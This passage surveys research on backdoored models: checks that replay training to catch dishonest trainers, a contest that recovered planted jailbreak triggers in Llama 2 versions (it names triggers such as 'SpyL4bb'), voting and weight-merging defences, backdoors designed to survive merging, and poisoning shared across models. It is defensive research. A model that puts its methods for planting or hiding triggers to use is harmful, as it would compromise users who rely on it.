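An attacker who expects the comparison can try to make a backdoored model resemble an honest one. Jia and colleagues found that this could work if the client compared weights directly, but it didn't work against Zest, even when the attacker knew exactly which reference pictures the client would use. The backdoored models moved closer to the honest ones but stayed outside the honest cluster. The designers of the defence devised these attacks themselves, so the results don't rule out a better attack.

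RTTD's comparison did less well in a later test. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to the language model Qwen3-4B, with six honest servers and one attacker who knew about the check. The attacker tried to change the model's predictions on 100 chosen inputs to specific wrong ones. With no check, this worked on 86% of the inputs. When the attacker's model had to stay close enough to the honest models to pass the check, it still worked on 64%.

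Su and colleagues' attack differs from a backdoor because it used no trigger. They chose inputs on which the model was already close to giving the attacker's answer, so a very small change was enough. A trigger that works on any stop sign requires a broader change, which should be easier to notice. They also tested only the comparison, not the whole of RTTD. Still, the result shows that a model can look honestly trained by this measure when someone has deliberately altered a few of its answers.

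### How many honest providers the test needs

In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the standard test needed about six honest providers to be more than 95% accurate, whether there were 8, 16 or 22 providers in total, so the honest share could be as low as 27%. In a majority vote among 22 models, 16 dishonest trainers could win if they all wanted the same answer, even if each needed its own sticker on the sign. RTTD can cope with that many because it searches for the models that agree most closely instead of counting votes.

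The reason for needing six is mostly statistical. With h honest providers, the cluster contains h(h − 1)/2 distances, and the test compares them with h − 1 distances for the provider under suspicion. The strongest possible evidence against a provider is that all of its distances lie above the whole cluster. If there are a distances in one set and b in the other, the p-value in that case is

2 / C(a + b, a),

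where C(a + b, a) counts combinations, as before.

| Honest providers | Distances in the cluster | Distances for the suspect | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |

With three or four honest providers, the p-value can never fall below 0.01, so the test can't flag anyone, however unusual their model is. With five, the p-value can fall below 0.01, but a slight overlap between the two sets may prevent this. Six providers allow for more overlap. The BERT test had only three honest providers, so its success must have depended on a different threshold or a different statistic.

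Jia and colleagues also tried a rule for smaller groups of providers that measures how far a provider's distances lie from the middle of the cluster. The rule gave perfect results with as few as five providers. They warn that they chose the cut-off to suit their own data and that it may not work elsewhere.

### Providers who collude

Three providers are too few even for this rule. If one is dishonest, there is only one pair of honest models, and the single distance between them can't form a cluster. Jia and colleagues suggest giving each provider the same job several times. They simulated three providers who each did the job five times. One was dishonest and returned the same backdoored model every time.

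This is equivalent to having 15 providers, five of whom collude. The distance between any two of the five identical models is zero, so these distances form a tighter cluster than the honest ones. But five models make only ten pairs, and the client is looking for a cluster of 45 distances, one for each pair among ten honest models. The 50 distances between an honest model and a backdoored one also clustered, but less tightly than the honest distances. RTTD found the right cluster and identified the dishonest provider.

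The comparison would have failed if the colluding group had been as large as the honest one. If eight of 16 providers return the same backdoored model, the distance is zero for all 28 pairs of those models, and no honest cluster can have a smaller variance. The client would take the colluders for the honest providers and flag everyone else. For the same reason, six honest providers out of 22 are enough only if no six of the other 16 collude.

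### What a check costs

The client doesn't have to repeat the whole of training. Let T be the total number of steps, and suppose the client checks m stretches of k steps with n providers. A provider who tampers with a single step, at a point it can't choose with the checks in mind, gets caught with probability

mk / T,

provided that the comparison always detects tampering when it looks in the right place. The other providers have to carry out mk(n − 1) extra steps.

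Jia and colleagues give the example of a training job with 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in all. If the client checks nine stretches with three providers, the chance of catching a one-step attack is 9/45, or 20%. The two additional providers together carry out 36,000 steps, which adds 40% to the computation for training.

Comparing the models also takes computation. If the client uses Zest's default settings and runs pictures in batches of 128, each signature takes 1,000 batches. Producing answers for a batch takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the 27 signatures in this example would take as much computation as 9,000 training steps, or another 10%.

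However, three providers are too few for the standard test. With eight providers, six of them honest, the same nine checks would add 140% to the training steps. With three providers who each repeat the job five times, the checks would add 280%. Training three complete classifiers for a majority vote adds 200%, and the majority can outvote one dishonest trainer no matter when it planted the backdoor. But the user has to run three models on every photograph.

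The 20% chance of detection applies to an attacker who succeeds by tampering only once. Backdoors can fade during later training, so the attacker may need to reinforce them. If a provider tampers with five of the 45 stretches, nine random checks have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. If it tampers with ten, the chance is 92%. An attacker would do best to plant the backdoor in the last stretch, because no further training would weaken it. Jia and colleagues point out that the provider doesn't know how many stretches there will be, and the client could also always check the last one.

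### Replaying the training of language models

Zest works only for models that choose among a fixed set of labels. Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that write text, and left the problem to later research. One way around it is to compare the models after a single training step. Honestly trained models diverge almost not at all in one step, so a simple comparison of weights may be enough.

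In *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor repeats individual training steps for language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, uses the batch of text the trainer claims to have used, and updates only the last layer or last few layers. In ordinary training, the first adjustment to those layers doesn't depend on whether the earlier layers change in the same step, so the auditor should get almost exactly the trainer's result. A larger difference suggests that the trainer used other data or another procedure.

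Checking a training step took about a third as long as running it. Seddik and colleagues report reliable detection when 10% of the training text was poisoned. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' experiments was thousands of times smaller, and a trainer who hides a few poisoned examples in a batch would change the weights much less. The method also needs an auditor with enough computing power to follow the training, which many clients lack.

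Spot checks take less computation because an auditor repeats only some stretches of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer save the weights before and after each stretch and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved files. A random number then determines which stretches the auditor will repeat, so the trainer can't behave well only on the stretches that will be checked. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma combine occasional replays with quick tests of the model's behaviour. They tried this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

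Su and colleagues return to voting. A committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of training, and its members decide by majority whether the trainer followed the recipe. They compare gradients, the numbers a learning algorithm uses to adjust each weight, rather than behaviour. They need to know how much gradients differ between honest trainers, so Su and colleagues measured the differences on ten kinds of graphics processor. When Su and colleagues applied limits set for one processor, dataset or configuration to another, the check rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches. It stopped all the attacks they tried, including the one that had changed 64% of the chosen predictions despite the RTTD comparison.

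Repeating 5% of the training with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computation. But a trainer who tampers with only one stretch has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues therefore require the trainer to pay a deposit, which is lost if the committee catches the tampering. By their formula, with a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the deposit must be about 0.95/0.045 ≈ 21 times what the backdoor is worth to the attacker, less the payment for the job. In their worked example, a deposit of about $493 is enough. For an attacker who would gain $1 million from a backdoor, the deposit would need to be about $21 million.

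### A client who trains its own comparison models

RTTD gets its honest models from competing providers, so it has to assume that enough of those providers are honest. A consumer protection authority with its own computers could avoid that assumption. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine such an authority in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. The authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a provider. It also trains a small pool of models itself with the same data and recipe, some clean and some with backdoors it has planted.

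The authority calculates the median distance from the provider's model to its own clean models. If the median is above a threshold, the authority concludes that the provider has planted a backdoor. It uses the threshold that best separates the clean models in the pool from the poisoned ones. This method needs fewer than 30 models, whereas some earlier detectors needed more than 1,000.

Berta and colleagues studied semantic backdoors, which respond to a natural kind of input, such as pictures of green cars, rather than to an added pattern. Detectors that search for a small sticker don't work well against these. Measuring distances doesn't depend on finding a pattern, and the best version of the method could often separate the clean and poisoned models completely. In that version, the authority asks the provider to use adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it.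 The authority then measures the distance using artificial pictures that it generates to bring out any hidden behaviour.

A provider that passes the test may still be dishonest with other customers, because it may recognise the authority's order or save its backdoors for more valuable targets. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that clients test a provider with a trial job before trusting it with a real one, and they acknowledge that this works only if an honest provider stays honest.

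### A competition to find triggers by comparing models

The methods so far help a client identify a suspicious model. Comparing models can also help to find the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on five versions of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. The organisers had trained each version to refuse harmful requests, but had also planted a different trigger in each that switched the refusals off. The triggers included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!"

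For each version, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers for safety, and a team's result was the sum of its average scores on the five versions, where lower was better. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

The best two of the 12 valid entries, with totals of −33.4 and −29.7, came from comparing the five models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The teams reasoned that the tokens in a trigger had appeared unusually often in one model's training, so their embeddings in that model should have moved further than usual. Since the other models had been trained with other triggers, those tokens should stand out in a comparison.

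The winning team compared each model with the other four in turn and listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. It kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists. For four of the five models, this reduced the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, and for the fifth it left 480. The full vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, but 62 candidates allow fewer than a billion. The team then searched the strings of candidates at random, changing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the model's answers more harmful.

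Krystof Mitka, who came second, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" For the second trigger, the comparison had produced only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed the rest. The third-placed team used a search that didn't compare the models' embeddings and scored −20.4 in total.

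The winning team kept only tokens that stood out against all four other models. This worked because each trigger was in only one model. If two of the five models had shared a trigger, its tokens might have moved similarly in both, and the team could have discarded them. A trigger shared between models could therefore get past this kind of search as well as a majority vote.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. All five models came from the same base model, so their embeddings were directly comparable. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% can be enough. Rando and colleagues think a defender is unlikely to have several such similar models in practice, and call for methods that don't need them. Dishonest trainers with access to the weights could use the same comparison to discover one another's triggers.

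The contest provides little evidence about whether a trigger planted in one version would have worked on another, because the report gives no results for that. One team submitted the same string for all five versions. It made the answers clearly more harmful on one of them, with a score of −3.8, while the scores on the others stayed above zero. But the string wasn't a planted trigger, and the affected version was also the one most easily disturbed by random strings.

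### Detectors that don't carry over either

Defenders often want to use one detector on many models. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested whether this works for agents based on six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The data were 1,198 records of agents at work, half of them with malicious behaviour. Each detector learned from 51 features of these records, such as how long each step took, which tools the agent used and how much data it read.

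Detectors trained on records from one model averaged 92.7% accuracy on new records from that model, but only 49.2%, no better than chance, on records from the other five. The features that indicated an attack differed from one model to another. Timing was especially unreliable, because a pause that is unusual for one model may be normal for another.

Voting didn't solve the problem. Sanna took a majority vote of the six detectors, one for each model, on every record, and the accuracy was only 62.8%. In most cases, five of the six detectors were being applied to a model they weren't made for, and they could easily outvote the one that was.

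A single detector trained on data from all six models, and given the identity of the model it was judging, reached 90.6%. Almost all of that improvement came from the wider training data, since a detector trained on the same data without the model's identity reached 89.8%. So a defender can cover many models with one detector, but needs examples of normal and malicious behaviour from each model, and may have to collect new examples after a major update.

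The study is only indirect evidence about backdoors planted during training, because Sanna simulated the attacks by putting malicious examples in the agents' instructions or tampering with their tools, and did not change the models' weights. The timing features may also reflect the speed of each company's servers as much as the behaviour of its model.

RTTD doesn't need examples of earlier attacks, because it works out what honest training looks like separately for each job. However, the client has to find enough honest providers every time.

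## Experiments that combine several parties' models or data

A client who can't identify the dishonest trainers can combine what everyone supplies and hope that the backdoors cancel out. The client can have the models vote on each answer, average their weights into one model, or train a single model on everyone's data. Researchers have tried all three methods with several dishonest parties, and one party's trigger fails much more reliably in some cases than in others.

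### A vote among seven backdoored models

Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, tested a voting defence similar to one Gao and colleagues had proposed five years earlier. They trained seven image classifiers, each representing a different provider, and planted a backdoor in every one. Each provider had its own trigger, which was a plain square, a checkerboard, a patch of random pixels or a faint overlay of another picture. All seven backdoors had the same target label, so any model that responded to another provider's trigger would add a vote for the attacker.

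Each provider poisoned 1% of its training data (160 photographs for CIFAR-10). This produced attack success rates of 76.4% to 99.5% on the individual CIFAR-10 models and at least 99.9% on models that classify handwritten digits.

The researchers compared a hard vote, which is an ordinary plurality vote, with a soft vote, which averages the scores that the models give to each label. They also used the seven models to train a new one, labelled the aggregation model in the table, and then used the aggregation model to train a smaller "student".

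| Method | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, digits | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft vote | 17.2% | 12.0% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Hard vote | 5.6% | 5.1% | 99.5% | 83.1% |
| Aggregation model | 0.1% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 68.6% |
| Student | 0.1% | 5.4% | 98.9% | 66.8% |
| One model without a backdoor | 0.0% | 2.9% | 99.4% | 85.3% |

Even when none of the seven trainers was honest, the hard vote stopped about 95% of attacks. It was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the best single model, which reached 78.8%.

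The soft vote probably did worse because one very confident model can outweigh several unsure ones. Suppose one of seven models is certain that a stop sign with a sticker on it is a speed limit sign. The sticker slightly confuses the other six, which each give "stop" a probability of 0.5 and "speed limit" 0.4. The hard vote is six to one for "stop". But the average probability is (1 + 6 × 0.4)/7 ≈ 0.49 for "speed limit" and 6 × 0.5/7 ≈ 0.43 for "stop", so the soft vote gives the attacker's answer.

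The 5.6% for the hard vote on digits is higher than it would have been if each trigger had worked only on its own model. In that case the vote would almost never have failed, because all seven models were more than 98% accurate on clean digits. The triggers didn't fool the model without a backdoor either, so some of the backdoored models must have responded to triggers that other providers had planted. All the backdoored models had learned to give the same label when something odd appeared in the picture, and some of the odd things looked alike. Heydari and colleagues had deliberately made three of the CIFAR-10 triggers about 75% similar, but they hadn't done this for the digits.

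This supports the suspicion that a dishonest trainer's model is more likely than an honest one's to respond to someone else's trigger. The paper describes a test of every trigger on each of the other six models, which would have measured this directly, but gives no results. The success rates in the table are averages over seven triggers, so if one trigger had caused all the hard vote's failures on digits, it would have worked 39% of the time.

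### Training a new model from the seven

Heydari and colleagues combined the seven models' outputs, although one sentence in their paper describes the aggregation model as a combination of the models' parameters. They averaged the models' scores on a small set of trusted, clean pictures, then trained a new network, the aggregation model, to match both the averages and the true labels. The student learned from the aggregation model in the same way. Both steps are forms of distillation, which can pass on a backdoor, but here very little of the attackers' behaviour carried over.

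The result was nearly perfect on digits. On CIFAR-10, the aggregation model's clean accuracy was 14.5 percentage points lower than the hard vote's, and it correctly labelled only 60.3% of pictures with a trigger, compared with 76.9% for the hard vote. The vote is therefore the better choice for accuracy, unless running seven networks takes too much computing power. The seven networks have about 57 million parameters in total, compared with 2.8 million for the aggregation model.

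The trusted pictures may also explain much of the method's success. There were about 4,000 of them for CIFAR-10, and a model trained on those alone would have no backdoor. Heydari and colleagues don't report how accurate such a model would be, so it is hard to tell how much the seven untrusted models added.

### Ownership marks in groups of language models

Related evidence comes from research on detecting stolen language models. Some companies plant a harmless backdoor in their own model so that they can prove ownership. A secret input makes the model give a particular reply, and a stolen copy will do the same. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, combined the outputs of three language models and found that one model's planted reply mostly or completely disappeared from the joint answers. The combined models'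 accuracy on ordinary questions generally stayed about the same or improved.

This is bad news for the owner of a stolen model, but it suggests that a user could suppress a malicious backdoor in the same way. The result also depended on how the models were combined. An existing method that averaged the models' probabilities over their top candidates for the next token suppressed some marks completely and others not at all. This fits the difference between hard and soft votes on images.

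### Why averaging weights can dilute a backdoor

Merging produces one model instead of a group, so the result takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The simplest method is to average the models' corresponding weights. This works only if the models have the same architecture, and normally they must also have started from the same base model. Otherwise, a neuron that detects red paint in one model may be averaged with a neuron that does something else in another, and the result is useless.

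Let W₀ stand for the base model's weights. Fine-tuning changes these weights, and if all the models learn the same task, much of the change, t, may be common to all of them. Suppose that one trainer also plants a backdoor, which adds a further change b. The average is then

W₀ + t + b/n.

The common task keeps its full strength, while the backdoor shrinks to 1/n of its original strength. Real fine-tuned models don't have identical values of t, but the same reasoning applies to whatever they share.

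A smaller b may still be enough to change the answer. Suppose a sticker adds 10 points to the score for "speed limit", and "stop" would otherwise lead by 3 points. If the effect shrinks in proportion to b, the sticker adds 5 points after two models are merged, 3.3 after three and 2.5 after four, so the attack works with two or three models but fails with four. Neural networks aren't generally this simple, but models fine-tuned from the same base come close, according to earlier findings that *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on. When researchers averaged such models' weights, the merged model's internal activations were close to the average of the originals' activations.

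*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found a sudden drop of this kind when testing a backdoor designed for merged language models. When the models were merged by plain averaging, the attack success rate was 91.7% for two models, 87.5% for three, 16.7% for four, 4.2% for five and zero for six or seven. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 prompts.

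Averaging can't remove a backdoor planted in the base model, because that backdoor is part of W₀, and W₀ keeps its full strength in the formula however many models the user merges.

### Merging models with different backdoors

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging models as a defence. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They made one clean model and five with different backdoors, all designed to change the answer to "negative". They poisoned 20% of the training data for each backdoored model. The table gives attack success rates before and after merging.

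| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with the clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Those five and the clean model merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Replacement with synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
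| Many ordinary words | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| Average | 95.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

The last column is above zero because rewriting a review can also make a model without a backdoor misclassify it. The realistic target is therefore 18.4%, and the merger of all six models came within five percentage points of that. The merged model also classified 92.9% of clean reviews correctly, slightly more than the backdoored models' average of 92.4%.

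Merging a backdoored model with four others that had their own backdoors was a better defence than merging it with one clean model. The formula predicts this, since merging two models keeps half of b and merging five keeps a fifth. Gao and colleagues had expected voting to behave the same way.

In a further test, Arora and colleagues varied the number of clean partner models, which were trained on other collections of reviews. For the rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 78.0% to 99.5% with one partner, 22.3% to 53.8% with two, and 13.1% with three. The choice of partner also mattered, and a model trained on reviews from the film site IMDb made almost no difference by itself.

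Merging also helped on most other tasks. When the task was sorting news articles by topic, the average attack success rate fell from 91.0% to 2.8%. When it was recognising offensive messages, the rate fell from 96.8% to 50.5%, but even the clean model had a rate of 42.4%. On the film reviews, seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave results similar to BERT's.

Arora and colleagues also tested a language model, taken from a public competition, that produced a malicious text after its trigger. Merging it with one clean model reduced the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. Adding one clean model had a much smaller effect in the film review experiment, so the number of models alone doesn't reliably predict how well merging works.

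Merging also protects less against a stronger backdoor. When a backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and its clean partner for only three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after merging. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the base model, which makes b larger relative to the clean model's changes. Merging more models gave more protection. When the researchers merged all six after different lengths of training, the results were usually close to the clean model's.

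### Backdoors that survive merging

Attackers can design backdoors to survive model merging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that existing backdoors had attack success rates below 20% after merging, because merging scaled down the attacker's changes. They then designed a backdoor that had a success rate above 90% after merging, even though only one of the merged models came from the attacker.

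That backdoor could also affect another party's task. The models in these experiments had learned different skills, and users merged them to get one model with all the skills. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attacker supplies a model for recognising everyday objects, and an honest party supplies one for road signs. The attacker's trigger can make the merged model classify a 120 km/h speed limit sign as a stop sign, even though the road-sign model originally contained nothing from the attacker.

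Merging models with different skills also keeps more of each model's changes. Plain averaging would weaken a skill that only one model has, just as it weakens a backdoor that only one model has. A popular alternative, task arithmetic, therefore adds 30% of every model's changes to the base weights, however many models there are. With six models, averaging keeps 17% of each model's changes, so task arithmetic keeps almost twice as much of a backdoor. Reducing the 30% enough to remove the backdoor would also weaken the skills.

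Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six image models, two of which had backdoors. Even with the best merging method available, attack success remained above 70% on the two backdoored models' tasks and averaged above 35% over all six. It also rose on tasks from clean models, including reading house numbers. The backdoors were of an existing type, so this result is less favourable to merging than Zhang and colleagues' finding that existing backdoors mostly disappeared. The two experiments used different attacks and different numbers of backdoored models, which may explain the difference.

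Their own defence searches for weights that seem to be connected with a backdoor and resets them to the base model's values. This lowered attack success by only 2 to 10 percentage points. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction. In their main test, one bad model among six produced an attack success rate of 98.42% after merging. They then added changes trained to counteract hidden triggers, using 10,000 ordinary photographs and no knowledge of the real trigger. Attack success fell to 0.49%, and average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. An attack they redesigned to get around this defence succeeded only 2.38% of the time. A stronger attack may yet appear, and a defender who has to repair the merged model can no longer rely on merging itself for protection.

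Fu and colleagues found that merging was similarly unreliable at removing ownership marks. Merging a marked model with one clean model removed the mark completely at one setting but had no effect at others.

### Several attackers poisoning the same data

When many parties contribute data to a single model, their backdoors can interfere with one another. Datta, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, using a shared image dataset. An honest party supplied 40% of the images, and the attackers supplied the rest in equal parts. The attackers didn't cooperate, and each poisoned a fifth of its own images with its own trigger, made of randomly placed coloured pixels. This table gives their average success rates.

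| Attackers | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 9.3% |

Adding a second attacker halved the success rate. Part of the decline may be due to the experiment's design, which gave each attacker less data as the number of attackers grew. The share of the whole collection that each attacker poisoned fell from 12% with one attacker to 0.12% with a hundred.

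Smaller shares don't seem to be the whole explanation. An attacker who poisoned more of its own data did better at the others' expense, but when all five attackers did this, they all did worse. Datta and colleagues compare the outcome to mutually assured destruction. (The setting that controlled the amount of poison also made the triggers cover more of each picture, so this isn't a clean test.)

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, repeated the experiment on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 89.8% with one attacker and averaged 12.1% with a hundred, little better than the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten labels. With the same increase in attackers, the success rate fell from 98.1% to 12.3% on house numbers and from 100% to 27.5% on handwritten digits. Results varied widely between attackers, so a few may have done much better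 than these averages.

### How the attackers interfere

If one attacker labels pictures containing coloured dots as "speed limit", training links dots to that label. But if a second attacker labels pictures containing slightly different dots as "warning", the link to "speed limit" raises the loss on the second attacker's examples. The model could learn to tell the two patterns apart, but that is harder than learning one label for all dots. With a hundred similar patterns and many conflicting labels, the model learns few of the intended links, and a trigger produces a more or less random answer.

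Models trained with several attackers had very different weights from a model trained with one, but adding further attackers changed the weights little, which fits this account. Datta and Shadbolt conclude that the model doesn't acquire a separate backdoor for each attacker. With five attackers, average attack success fell below 40% in every network they tried, from about 16,000 parameters to 129 million, so a lack of network capacity isn't the reason.

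Attackers can avoid much of the conflict by choosing the same target label. In one test with five attackers whose triggers partly overlapped, success rates were between 2% and 15% when each chose a different label, and between 89% and 98% when all chose the same one. With a hundred attackers and a common label, the average was 99.8%. When the label is shared, all the attackers train the model to link the overlapping part of their patterns to it, so that part works as a common trigger. When Datta and Shadbolt made the triggers as different as possible, a common label no longer helped much, and a hundred attackers averaged only 23.8%.

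Other studies have found that one model can contain several backdoors without much interference between them. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" as triggers in a language model, and none of them weakened the others. A model can easily distinguish three names, which isn't true of a hundred patterns of coloured dots. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) reports that backdoors from up to ten independent attackers can coexist in one image model.

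The order of the attacks may also matter. According to *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), a backdoor learned from poisoned data tends to fade when someone later trains another into the model, because new training can overwrite old behaviour. But backdoors that attackers write directly into the weights can coexist, even if the attackers don't know about one another. A user therefore can't count on backdoors interfering with one another, especially when there are only a few attackers or the triggers are clearly different.

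### Why interference is different from non-transferability

Non-transferability protects a user even if there is only one attacker. Interference occurs only when at least two attackers' poisoned examples conflict, so a shared model has no protection against a lone attacker.

Interference between attackers also doesn't restore the correct answer. The model may not give a stickered stop sign the label any particular attacker wants, but it often won't label it a stop sign either. For a car, a random label can be as dangerous as the one the attacker chose. In Datta and Shadbolt's test with a hundred attackers, the model correctly labelled only 15.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a trigger. When the triggers were as different as possible, it was correct about 58% of the time.

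For one defence, Datta and colleagues trained a separate model for each contributor, using everyone's data except that contributor's own. When a contributor later submitted a picture, the system used the model that had never seen that contributor's data. The triggers nearly always failed, with attack success between 1.3% and 2.4% on handwritten digits and between 2.1% and 7.4% on CIFAR-10, for one to a hundred attackers. This is in effect a direct test of non-transferability, because each trigger was tried on a model that had learned from any other attackers' poisoned pictures but not from those of the attacker who planted it.

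This defence works only if the system can identify who submitted each picture. It would also fail if two attackers used the same trigger, because leaving out one attacker's data would leave the other's in place. A vote among separately trained models doesn't require the user to know who placed the trigger.

Only voting among separate models therefore keeps one party's backdoor isolated, provided the parties haven't used the same poisoned data or base model. Merging lets part of the backdoor into the common model, and whether the backdoor still works depends on the attack and on how the user combines the weights. Pooling data exposes the common model to every poisoned example, so a lone attacker can succeed almost as well as if no one else had contributed.

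## Experiments in which one trigger works on several models

Bouger and colleagues used the same eight triggers in models from two companies, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, to study how backdoors interact. They planted the triggers in each model themselves, with about 500 poisoned examples per backdoor, and set aside the cases in which a model failed to learn one. A trigger that works on both models in this experiment is therefore not a counterexample to non-transferability.

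A trigger would contradict non-transferability only if it worked on a model that never acquired the backdoor. Heydari and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of this, since some of the seven backdoored models seem to have responded to other providers' triggers, though too rarely to win many votes. In most other published cases, the same backdoor got into each model through shared data, shared base weights or a single attacker. These cases are consistent with non-transferability, but they defeat a majority vote just as well.

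### Honest trainers with the same poisoned data

Suppose three honest firms each train a language model on the same collection of web text, in which someone has hidden a few hundred poisoned documents. The firms have no triggers of their own and don't share plans, but because they all trained on the same poisoned data, they unknowingly fail to meet Gao and colleagues' condition for a vote.

Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that the firms would get little protection from training a larger model or from adding a lot of clean text, which makes the poison a smaller share of the total. They found that 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size, in an experiment with 72 models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text, with three random seeds for each combination of settings. To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when each token is hard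 to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. A user who fine-tuned both models on one poisoned dataset could therefore get the same backdoor in both, even though the base models came from competing companies.

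How the vote fails depends on the attacker's aim. If the trigger makes three models output random gibberish, their answers would all differ and the vote would return nothing. If it makes them comply with harmful requests, and the user takes a vote on whether to comply, all three would vote yes.

The firms' later training might still make their models respond differently to the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted their German-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Attack success was nearly 100% each time, but fell at different rates as they continued training on clean text. If later training removed the backdoor from two of the three firms' models, the vote would work again. A user couldn't count on this, since Hu, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived every later stage of training.

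### The same two triggers in three Gaperon models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted two harmless backdoors in a family of French and English language models for other researchers to study. The models, also called Gaperon, were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French and the other from English to German. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data, which contained 25,600 examples for each trigger. A model saw each example only once during training.

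Godey and colleagues then added the triggers to 1,000 new English documents. The table shows how often each model switched language.

| Model size (parameters) | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The same triggers work at all three model sizes, and slightly better in the larger models. A majority vote among the three would be a worse defence than using any one of them, because if the models failed independently, at least two would switch to French on 99.8% of documents, more often than any one does alone.

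All three models learned the triggers from the same kind of poisoned data, so the result is no evidence that the Latin words would affect a model trained without it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, help to explain why models of every size learned the backdoor so easily. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that mattered most when the trigger was present, and those that mattered most when the model was continuing a French or German text without it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German, whereas chance would have produced almost no overlap. Training on the poisoned examples apparently only had to connect the Latin words to components that the model already used to choose a language.

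The connection is fairly specific. Lasnier and colleagues compared the triggers with made-up Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens but would not switch the language.

The order of the words matters much less. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the three words of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Two attackers who chose the same three words in different orders could therefore activate each other's backdoors. A filter that blocked only the original phrase would miss most of the other versions.

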